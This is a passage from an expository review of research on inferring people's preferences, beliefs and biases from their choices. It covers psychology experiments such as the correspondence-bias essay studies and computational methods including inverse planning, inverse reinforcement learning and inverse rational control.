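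The experiment also provides little evidence about how people recognise bad planning. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios but excluded five from the analysis because those five made no sense for a rational agent. Their model allows for ignorance and a little randomness, but not for weakness of will, which Evans and colleagues included in a separate restaurant experiment. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires, so the correlations measure whether people reason like the model, not whether their judgements are accurate.

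### Choices with the options in view

Observers also need to know what a person could have chosen instead. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card had one or more bags of sweets and showed which one somebody had picked. The chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half the students had cards with electric shocks instead of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

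The card that students ranked highest showed someone taking a single X instead of a bag of four other sweets. A card showing someone taking X and three other sweets instead of one sweet ranked much lower, because almost anyone would prefer four sweets to one.

Jern and colleagues' model adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to calculate the probability of each choice, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choice a person makes. In one of their examples, each sweet is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so an observer who has seen nothing expects X to be worth 1.40. The estimate rises to 1.51 after the person picks X over one other sweet, and to 1.56 after they pick it over two. If X was the only option, the estimate stays at 1.40.

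The model's ranking of the cards correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and at 0.90 for shocks. It did less well with individual students in the shock group, where a rule based on a single feature of the card fitted better for 21 of the 39 whose rankings Jern and colleagues analysed.

Students ranked the cards with only one bag lowest, even below cards on which every bag contained X, although neither kind of card gives any evidence of whether the person likes X. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that the person had no choice. So when people can see that there was only one option, they don't treat taking it as a sign that the person likes it.

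In another experiment, 30 participants judged that someone who made the same choice several times probably liked X more than someone who made it once. This inference is reasonable if random influences affect each choice independently. It would be a mistake for the ten lunches at shop X, because one false belief could explain all ten.

Children make some of these allowances too. Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the psychologists behind the food-truck study, has found with other colleagues that children treat a choice as better evidence of what a person likes if the person knew about the options than if they didn't. Children also distinguish between someone who can't do something and someone who won't. The naive learner misses both distinctions. But Baker and colleagues tested only adults, and they leave open the age at which children could solve the food-truck problems.

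### Essays written to order

In the best-known experiments on how people get this wrong, the readers knew about the constraint. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 American students a short exam essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some learned that the exam question had let the writer pick a side, and others that it had told the writer which side to take. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour):

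| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap halved, so the students made some allowance for the exam question, but they still thought writers told to defend Castro were much more favourable to him than writers told to criticise him. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that behaviour reflects a person's character or opinions even when the situation could explain it.

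Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instructions or doubted the story. In a second experiment, they presented the essays as debate speeches and asked how much choice the speaker had. Students who read an assigned speech for Castro rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 was complete freedom. Even so, the attitudes students inferred from assigned speeches for and against Castro differed by 17.6 points. The gap remained when students first had to write an assigned speech themselves. A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation, and the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments. Students again inferred attitudes from assigned speeches.

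The correspondence bias has held up better than many findings in psychology. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 experiments, each in more than 60 laboratories. Medical Xpress (2018), a science news site, reports that only 14 of the findings replicated, including the correspondence bias. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the team repeated a later essay study rather than the original Castro experiments.

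Psychologists disagree more about whether the readers are reasoning badly. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points out that an assigned essay is worthless as evidence only under two conditions. Whoever assigned the side must have ignored the writer's opinion, and the instruction must affect supporters and opponents equally. Readers tend to doubt the second condition, because they expect someone who disagrees with the assigned side to write a half-hearted essay. Jennings puts this expectation into a formula:

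expected position of the essay = (1 − s) × writer's attitude + s × assigned position

Here s is the strength of the pressure, from 0 for none to 1 for irresistible. Suppose one student in ten supports Castro, with an attitude of +2, and the other nine oppose him, with an attitude of −2. The teacher asks for an essay at +2, and actual essays vary around the expected position with a standard deviation of 1. A reader sees an essay at exactly +2. If s = 0, the probability that the writer supports Castro is 99.7%. If s = 1, it stays at 10%, because everyone would have written much the same essay. If s = 0.5, opponents would write a neutral essay on average, so an essay at +2 raises the probability to 45%.

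A reader who only partly allows for the assignment may therefore be reasoning correctly from an assumption about how people write under pressure. Jennings reproduced the pattern of the Castro results this way. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* makes a stronger defence, arguing that researchers saw errors in the classic results only because they compared them with a standard that assumes situations and dispositions completely determine behaviour.

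But correct reasoning from a wrong assumption still gives wrong answers. Jennings cites research in which participants read essays that other participants had written under instruction, then estimated the writers' attitudes. The estimates were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. Jennings concludes that such judgements may be consistent with people's assumptions but are probably inaccurate. If so, these readers have the same problem as a learner with a misspecified behavioural model, because they apply Bayes' rule properly but overestimate how much an essay reflects its writer's real opinion.

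This can't be the whole explanation, though. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* describes three studies in which participants had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour. They still showed the bias, even when they could have corrected for the situation by simple subtraction, and they showed it towards inanimate objects too.

### Constraints out of sight

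The students in Jern and colleagues' study took careful account of the options when they had 47 cards to compare, but people usually see one choice at a time. For *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*, Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026) studied this situation in six experiments with 10,092 American adults. In the first, a restaurant menu offered either two or six side dishes. Some participants picked one and rated how much they liked it. Others learned what somebody else had picked and predicted how much that person would like it.

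People who chose for themselves liked their dish more when they had six to choose from, since a longer menu is more likely to include something that suits them. Observers consistently underestimated this effect. The choosers' own ratings showed how much menu size mattered, which gave this experiment a measure of accuracy that the food-truck study lacked.

Observers came closer when they considered menus of several sizes together, when they had to recall the menu's size before answering, or when the researchers described the decision as ranking the options instead of choosing one. The observers evidently understood that the number of options matters but didn't usually think about it. This would explain why Jern and colleagues' students did so well, since sorting the cards made them compare menus of different sizes.

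Observers can also overestimate how much one feature of an option mattered to the person who chose it. Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019), in *I know why you voted for Trump*, found across seven studies that the more extreme a feature is, the more important observers think it was to the person. If a candidate has an extreme position on one issue, for example, people tend to assume the candidate's voters care especially about that issue. Some voters do, but others may have supported the candidate for a different reason and put up with the extreme position. Barasz told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the team had no data on how often the inference is wrong.

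Baker and colleagues suggest that people may do better with food trucks because moving through space to get food is a very old problem, in which the main concern is distance. People may plan such trips efficiently and be good at recognising when others do. The animations also showed participants what the student could see at each step. Baker and colleagues add that people may assume efficient planning even in situations where others don't plan well, and so overestimate how rational they are.

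In everyday life, observers have to work out for themselves what options a person had. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that standard experiments skip this step, because the experimenter supplies the possible actions and their costs. In their example, sharing a burrito suggests that two people are close, unless they had run out of money or the food truck had almost run out of food.

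Chen and colleagues used a language model to list other things the people in short everyday stories might have done. They then fed these alternatives into a model like Baker's that also included how uncomfortable each action would be. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the combined model captured people's inferences about desires, relationships and physical surroundings. So people can fill in missing options when a story gives them relevant details. But someone who has only the woman's receipts from shop X, and has never seen the steps outside shop Y, would have little reason to think of the steps.

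## How can a learner infer beliefs and values together?

A learner can infer a person's beliefs and values together through inverse planning. It considers many hypothetical people with different beliefs and values, calculates what each would do, and gives more weight to those whose behaviour matches what it saw. Psychologists used this method in the food-truck study to predict people's judgements. Evans and colleagues built a version for machines that learn what people value, and it allows for false beliefs and weakness of will at the same time.

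### Planning on a false belief

Evans and colleagues imagine a person walking across a small grid to eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. Five quantities describe the person:

θ = (p, U, Y, k, β)

Here p is what the person believes before setting out, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open. U is the reward function, and k measures how steeply the person discounts later rewards. Y records whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they foresee how this will affect their own choices. β means the same as in the lunch example.

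People also learn as they walk. If someone gives probability p(s) to the world being in state s and then observes o, their new belief is

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

They then choose action a with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected value:

EU(a) = Σ p(s | o) × [U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of later steps]

The symbol Σ means a sum over every state the person considers possible, and d is the number of steps before the reward arrives. The value of later steps comes from applying the same formula to what the person expects to see and do next.

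The probabilities in this sum are the person's own. Someone with a false belief can therefore follow every formula perfectly and still walk to a shop that is shut. The learner runs the calculation in reverse with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Each candidate θ describes a person's beliefs and biases as well as their reward function. The naive learner from the lunch example is a special case in which p always matches the truth.

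### The closed noodle shop

In one of the paper's examples, a man reaches the vegetarian café by a long route, and the noodle shop is closed. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Suppose the café is worth 5 to him and the long route costs 2 more in effort than the direct one. Noodles are worth either 10 or 0 to him, and he thinks there is either a 90% or a 10% chance that the noodle shop is open. If he gets there and it is open, he will eat noodles if he likes them better. Otherwise he will carry on to the café. For a man who values noodles at 10 and is 90% sure that the shop is open, the long route is better by 0.9 × (10 − 5) − 2 = 2.5. With β = 1 and no discounting, he takes it with probability e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 1) = 0.92. If all four combinations start out equally likely, the learner ends up with these probabilities:

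| Value of noodles | His estimate that the shop is open | Advantage of the long route | Probability that he takes it | Probability of this explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10% | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 90% | −2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 10% | −2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The learner now assigns a probability of 0.82 to the hypothesis that he likes noodles, although he never ate any. A learner that assumed he knew the shop was closed would calculate a probability of 0.12 for the long route whether or not he liked noodles, so it would learn nothing about that preference. It would have to treat the detour as a random mistake or conclude that he enjoys walking.

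Evans and colleagues' model shows the same link between belief and value. If the man strongly believes that the noodle shop is open, his path is most plausible when he likes noodles a lot. If he doesn't believe it's open, the path is equally plausible however much he likes noodles.

The woman's false belief that shop Y was closed was harder to infer, because it kept her away from Y and her behaviour didn't reveal it. People who wrongly think that something is available may go and look for it, which gives a learner evidence of their mistake.

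### Doughnuts twice, café once

Alternatively, the man may have taken the detour to avoid temptation, since the direct route to the café passes a doughnut shop.

The formula for expected value allows for this by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, which is called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

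Each restaurant in the model has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 at first and −9 afterwards, while a meal at the café is worth 2 and then 6. Without discounting, the café is clearly better, by 8 to 1. With k = 1, the man's preference depends on where he is standing:

| Where he is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps from the doughnut shop, five from the café | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7 | 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.2 |
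| At the doughnut shop, two steps from the café | 10/1 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2 |

If he doesn't foresee the change, he sets off for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. If he does, he takes the long way round, provided there is one.

Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to eat at the café once. The model nonetheless gave a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that the person preferred the café. Someone who prefers the café but has trouble resisting doughnuts might well eat them twice, but someone who prefers doughnuts has no obvious reason to walk a long way to the café. A model without this kind of discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

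A probability of 0.59 is only weak support for the café, and it rose when the model started with a lower prior probability that the person chose very randomly. The model also defines the person's preference by the undiscounted values, which is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe. Someone else might say that the person really wanted the doughnuts at the time.

### Comparing the model with human judges

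The walkers, like the student in the food-truck study, are imaginary, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. They assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the path that ended at the doughnut shop or the long route to the café. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge, and two earlier episodes had suggested that the walker liked the café best. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the doughnut path, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the long route. Wanting variety, liking long walks and simply preferring doughnuts scored lower.

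In the second experiment, people saw no earlier episodes and weren't told that the walker knew the facts. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut path in their own words, and 40 explained the long route. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model and the judges agreed on the three best explanations for each path. Temptation did worse in the model because it requires a narrow range of values. The café has to be attractive enough for the walker to set out for it, but not so attractive that the walker resists the doughnuts.

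In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. The result is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnut shop.

Researchers have to give the model the map, the facts that the walker might be wrong about, the possible biases and a prior for each unknown in advance. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over limited ranges, divided the ranges into a grid and had a computer check every combination. The model could infer a false belief about the noodle shop only because they had included that possibility. Their priorities for later work included more realistic settings and a standard of success other than agreement with people.

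### Wrong ideas about the controls

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who act sensibly given a mistaken idea of how the controls work. Suppose a player wants to reach the right-hand edge of a grid and thinks that the "up" key moves her right. She presses it repeatedly and moves up instead. A learner that assumed she understood the keys would conclude that she wanted to reach the top.

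The proposed remedy is for the learner to study a person's beliefs first, on tasks where it already knows her goal. If she is trying to go right and presses "up", the learner can infer that she thinks the "up" key moves her right. When she later presses "up" on a task with an unknown goal, the learner can infer that she wants to go right.

The behavioural model is again the Boltzmann formula, now applied to a sequence of moves:

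P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = expected value, according to T, of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total value the person expects from taking action a in situation s. T contains the probabilities the person gives to each possible next situation s′, and R is the reward function. V(s) is the value of being in situation s, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Ordinary IRL sets T equal to the real effects of the controls and searches for R. On the training tasks, Reddy and colleagues instead fix R and search for T.

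The computer adjusts T, together with a separate Q for each task, to make the following as small as possible:

−Σ log P(observed action) + (ρ/2) × Σ [Q(s, a) − the value that T implies for it]²

The first sum is small when the model makes the person's actions likely. The second is small when the person's expectations are consistent with a single set of beliefs about the controls, and ρ sets how much this consistency matters. All tasks share the same T, because the person's beliefs about the controls shouldn't change with the goal.

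With only one task, the learner could explain the player's behavior perfectly with the silly assumption that she thinks every key leads straight to the target. Using several targets helps rule this out, because one key can't lead from the same square to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T to moves that the real controls allow. The learner could then still infer that the player confuses "left" with "down", but not that she expects a key to carry her across the whole grid.

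The method therefore depends on knowing the person's goals in the training tasks and how the controls really work. It also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change while the learner is observing. The algorithm can in principle run without known goals, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. This problem is similar to the one that follows from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, and knowing the goals is one way to avoid it.

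Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs they had chosen. Some users mixed up what the four movement keys did on a seven-by-seven grid, where any square could be the target. The method recovered their beliefs more accurately when it had more training tasks, and when users had the same wrong idea on every square rather than one that varied from square to square. Another simulated user steered an object with momentum but acted as though the keys set its speed directly, and so kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered this user's false belief that the object had no inertia.

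They also tested whether the inferred beliefs helped a learner find a user's values. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the keys, failed to learn the right rewards, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had inferred. A variant of the algorithm from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

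### Lunar Lander

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one and had gentler forces.

An assistant used this fitted version of the game to help them. Whenever a player pressed a key, it calculated where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game, then carried out the real action with the most similar effect. It needed no information about where the player wanted to land. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it. With help, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

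Nobody knew what the players believed, so their improvement is only indirect evidence that the method inferred their beliefs correctly. The slower game might also fit players who understood the physics but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones demand too much thought. The assistant might help in either case, but teaching players the correct physics would help only those who had it wrong. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't compare it with assistance that simply slowed the spacecraft down.

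The study with real players tested only whether the method could help them steer, so the evidence that it improves value learning comes from the simulated users.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have a harder version of the problem, because they can't ask an animal what it believes or be sure how much effort it will spend on a reward. Inverse rational control estimates both at once by assuming that the animal does the best it can given its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Baylor College of Medicine gives the example of a hunter that acts on the belief that prey is plentiful nearby. Its behaviour can be rational given that belief and still be a poor way to hunt.

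In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the idea on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured signal gives an unreliable clue about whether any is there. The animal can wait, move between the boxes or press a button to open one. Food gives a reward of 1, and pressing the button subtracts 0.3.

In the first box, food really appears with a probability of 0.15 per step when there is none, and disappears with a probability of 0.05 when there is some. The animal thinks these figures are 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving the colours aside, the probability of food changes at each step according to

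new probability = old probability × (1 − chance of disappearing) + (1 − old probability) × chance of appearing

After the animal empties the box, the true probability of food rises from 0 to 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37 over the next three steps. The animal believes it rises to 0.20 and then 0.34. Suppose the animal thinks only about its next press, so it presses as soon as it expects more than 0.3 units of food. It will press after two steps, whereas an animal with accurate beliefs would wait for three.

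A researcher who saw this could instead conclude that the animal had accurate beliefs and that pressing reduced its reward by only 0.25, since such an animal would also press after two steps. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher could halve the value of the food. An animal with false beliefs would then wait seven steps, until it thought the probability was above 0.6, while one with accurate beliefs would wait five steps, until the probability was above 0.5.

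Wu and colleagues fit all the beliefs and costs together to a long record of behaviour, rather than looking for one decisive test like this. The behaviour comes from simulated animals that plan many steps ahead. The method starts with a guess at the parameters and estimates what the animal believed at each moment. It then adjusts the parameters to make the animal's actions more likely, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. It recovered the simulated animals' beliefs and costs.

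This version assumes that the researcher sees the same clues as the animal. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, removed that assumption by averaging over what the animal might have perceived. They used a task in which a target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground and vanishes. The animal has to steer to where it was, judging its own movement from the passing texture of the ground. The estimate of the animal's parameters θ, which cover its beliefs, perception and costs, is the one that maximises

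Σ [log P(what it perceived | true situation, θ) + log P(action | belief, θ)]

summed over time and over many samples of what the animal might have perceived. Kwon and colleagues avoided solving a new planning problem for every candidate θ by first training one neural network to act well across the whole range of possible parameters. With data on 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the parameters of the simulated agents. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) added simulated brain activity to the feeding-box task, and again recovered the agents' beliefs and rewards.

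*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the first use of inverse rational control on real experimental data. The fitted model reproduced a monkey's behaviour well. It indicated that the monkey changed how much it relied on its senses when the joystick behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side. A related method in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* uses recordings of people following a moving target with a cursor to estimate how much they dislike the effort of moving, how accurately they see the target and how they think it moves.

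Researchers can't check the beliefs they infer against what a real animal or person actually believes, and a model can fit the behavior well but still get the beliefs wrong. Because they designed the task, they do know how it really works and which quantities a subject might misjudge. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers. If it thought that emptying one box refilled the other, none of their candidate parameters would describe its beliefs correctly, and the error might distort the fitted costs.

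### Larger problems

These methods take a lot of computation because the learner has to work out how each hypothetical person would plan. As Rawat and Rust note, a grid with N points for each of d variables has N^d points. If a person might be wrong about whether each of ten shops is open, and the learner considers ten probabilities for each shop, it has ten billion possible beliefs to check before it considers values. Researchers have fitted very large models of what people value, such as the one for Google Maps. But Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters to model what users believed in their continuous tasks, and thought that using more would require better ways to rule out false explanations.

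Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together for much more complex movements, using simulated bodies in the physics program MuJoCo. Their method looks for the rewards and beliefs that give the highest average value of

log P(expert's action) + λ × log P(what happened next, according to the expert's beliefs)

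The number λ represents how accurate the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are. If λ is 0, the learner can attribute to the expert any beliefs that help explain the actions. If λ is large, those beliefs must match what really happened. Wei and colleagues note that without some such restriction, nobody can tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic expectations.

Their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings. But they measured how well the resulting system performed, and according to their analysis, the system handles unfamiliar situations best when the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are highly accurate. The work helps with scaling up learning from skilled demonstrators, but it helps less when the demonstrator is badly mistaken.

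Other researchers have tried to make the inference faster. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) trains a neural network in advance, so that the learner doesn't have to solve each decision problem from scratch. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) extends inverse planning to longer tasks, in which an agent starts by thinking that an object could be in any possible location. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model to estimate beliefs from what a person saw and did when exact calculation is impractical.

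Some projects simplify the problem by leaving out false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and its whole history of beliefs, but then assumes that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, apply IRL to mice hunting crickets and learning a maze to infer how the animals' rewards change over time. The models predict new actions accurately, but a mouse learning a maze is also finding out where the paths lead, so some of what looks like a change in its rewards could be a change in what it knows.

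Models of what people believe have become easier to write. Evans and colleagues wrote their hypothetical people as short programs, and *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes memo, a programming language designed for writing such models. In one example, a sweet box contains a pencil, and a friend who has seen only the label has to guess what is inside. A few lines of memo can represent the friend's false belief and predict that they will guess sweets.

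A person usually still has to decide which beliefs to include. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that inverse planning can compare explanations once a model specifies the relevant beliefs and goals and how they are connected, and that a recent system automates part of this work. The choice of programming language can matter too. A simpler version of memo can represent what the friend knows but cannot represent a belief that differs from the observer's own. The closest model a programmer can write in it gives the friend direct access to the true contents of the box, so the friend guesses that it contains a pencil.

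## Can a learner work out a person's biases and thinking limits?

Evans and colleagues built into their model the possibility that people discount later rewards. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can badly misjudge what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, a common error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. A learner that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoyed the long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

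### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to have the learner infer the person's bias from the data. They used a neural network as the planner, the part of Mindermann and Armstrong's model that turns values into behaviour. The network received a map and a reward function and produced a policy. A computer could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies matched the person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

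If the network and the rewards can both vary freely, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies, and the data aren't enough to identify the right pair. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in all similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person consistently seeks out what they dislike, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions.

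In one version, the learner was given rewards describing what the person wanted in 7,000 tasks. It used them to learn how the person planned, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000 tasks. In the other version, the learner was given none of the rewards but assumed that the person was close to rational. It first trained its network to copy a simulated rational planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's policies.

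The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. All the demonstrators were simulated. One planned perfectly and five had a bias:

- Two discounted hyperbolically, and only one of these foresaw its own temptations.
- One looked only a few steps ahead.
- One was too confident that its moves would go as intended, and one was not confident enough.

Each of the six also had a noisy double that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

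| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a rational starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a near-rational planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

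On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But with noiseless demonstrators, learning was no better than assuming rationality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that the learner can identify the best square if a demonstrator eventually reaches it, and that a planner will then score well by going there and staying. The mazes may therefore have been too easy to show how much harm misreading a bias can do.

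The network also planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the rational demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that approximate planning lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. This is true of the demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact calculation did much worse than the learned networks. It scored only 9% for two demonstrators, presumably because it treated their random moves as deliberate.

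The rational starting point was essential. Without it, the learner collected only 3% of the available reward. Yet it predicted 72% of the rational demonstrator's moves in new mazes, while the version with the starting point predicted 64%. This fits Christiano's argument that better predictions don't guarantee a better understanding of what someone wants.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality

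Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, set aside the difficulty of learning a bias and asked how much a learner could gain if it already knew the bias exactly. A standard planning program finds the value of each situation by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

For each action a, the program considers every situation s′ that might follow. It adds the immediate reward R to the discounted value of what comes later, and weights the total by the probability of s′. The value of the current situation, V(s), is the total for the best action. Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to one part of the formula:

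| Bias | Change |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Replace the best action with a Boltzmann-weighted average over all the actions |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to a power n, then rescale so that they add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Count a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c × log(1 + r) |
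| Caring mostly about the best moment | Replace the sum of present and future reward with something closer to the larger of the two |
| Short-sightedness | Reduce γ, or stop after a few repetitions |

For example, a person with ω = 3.16 who faces an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or 0 would act as if the outcome worth 1 had a 96% chance. The table leaves out hyperbolic discounting, which Chan and colleagues also included.

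In one experiment, simulated people with each bias acted in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and the learner was told which bias the person had. After 30 moves, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner inferred the rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 helped the most. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

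A rational person may do the same thing whatever their exact values are. If the woman at shop X were perfectly rational and knew that both shops were open, she would go to X every day whether it was worth one unit more than Y or three. If she followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she would go to X on 73% of days in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner could work out how much more she liked X from how often she went to Y. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner can infer nothing about the rewards from rational behaviour, but everything about them from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. But the learner needs to know β, since a wrong guess would rescale the values it infers.

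Short-sightedness can also reveal what a person values. In one small grid, the larger reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a hole, and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person takes the detour to the larger reward in both cases. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the learner can tell which value it has.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, and the learner started by giving each a probability of 25%. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's typical probability for the true one stayed at 25%. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed sometimes went off the road to overtake, and the typical probability rose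 to 50%.

These gains disappeared when the learner treated the biases as Boltzmann noise. Its inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Suppose someone heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

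In many cases, the learner did much better than the Boltzmann learner if it knew the type of bias but had the strength wrong. It even did better when it assumed a different kind of short-sightedness from the real one. However, Chan and colleagues note that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias. They raise the possibility of training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks for robots, but they tested only simulated people, and real people might not follow such instructions consistently.

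### Plans that fail

Even someone without a bias can fail because planning takes effort. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model people who plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again. Their main example is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once. A character who wants the blue gem uses their first key on a door that brings them closer to it, without realising that they should have collected two other keys first. They can no longer reach the gem, but anyone watching can tell that they wanted it.

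The model gives the character a random limit on how many positions to consider. Within that limit, the character is likelier to explore positions that look promising:

P(explore position s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s)] / ν)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the distance from there to the gem, and ν measures how erratic the search is. The estimate doesn't account for locked doors, so a short search can lead the character into a dead end. When the search reaches its limit, the character goes to the last position they chose and plans again from there.

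The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step and discards unlikely ones. It extends a plan only when the character reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal in advance.

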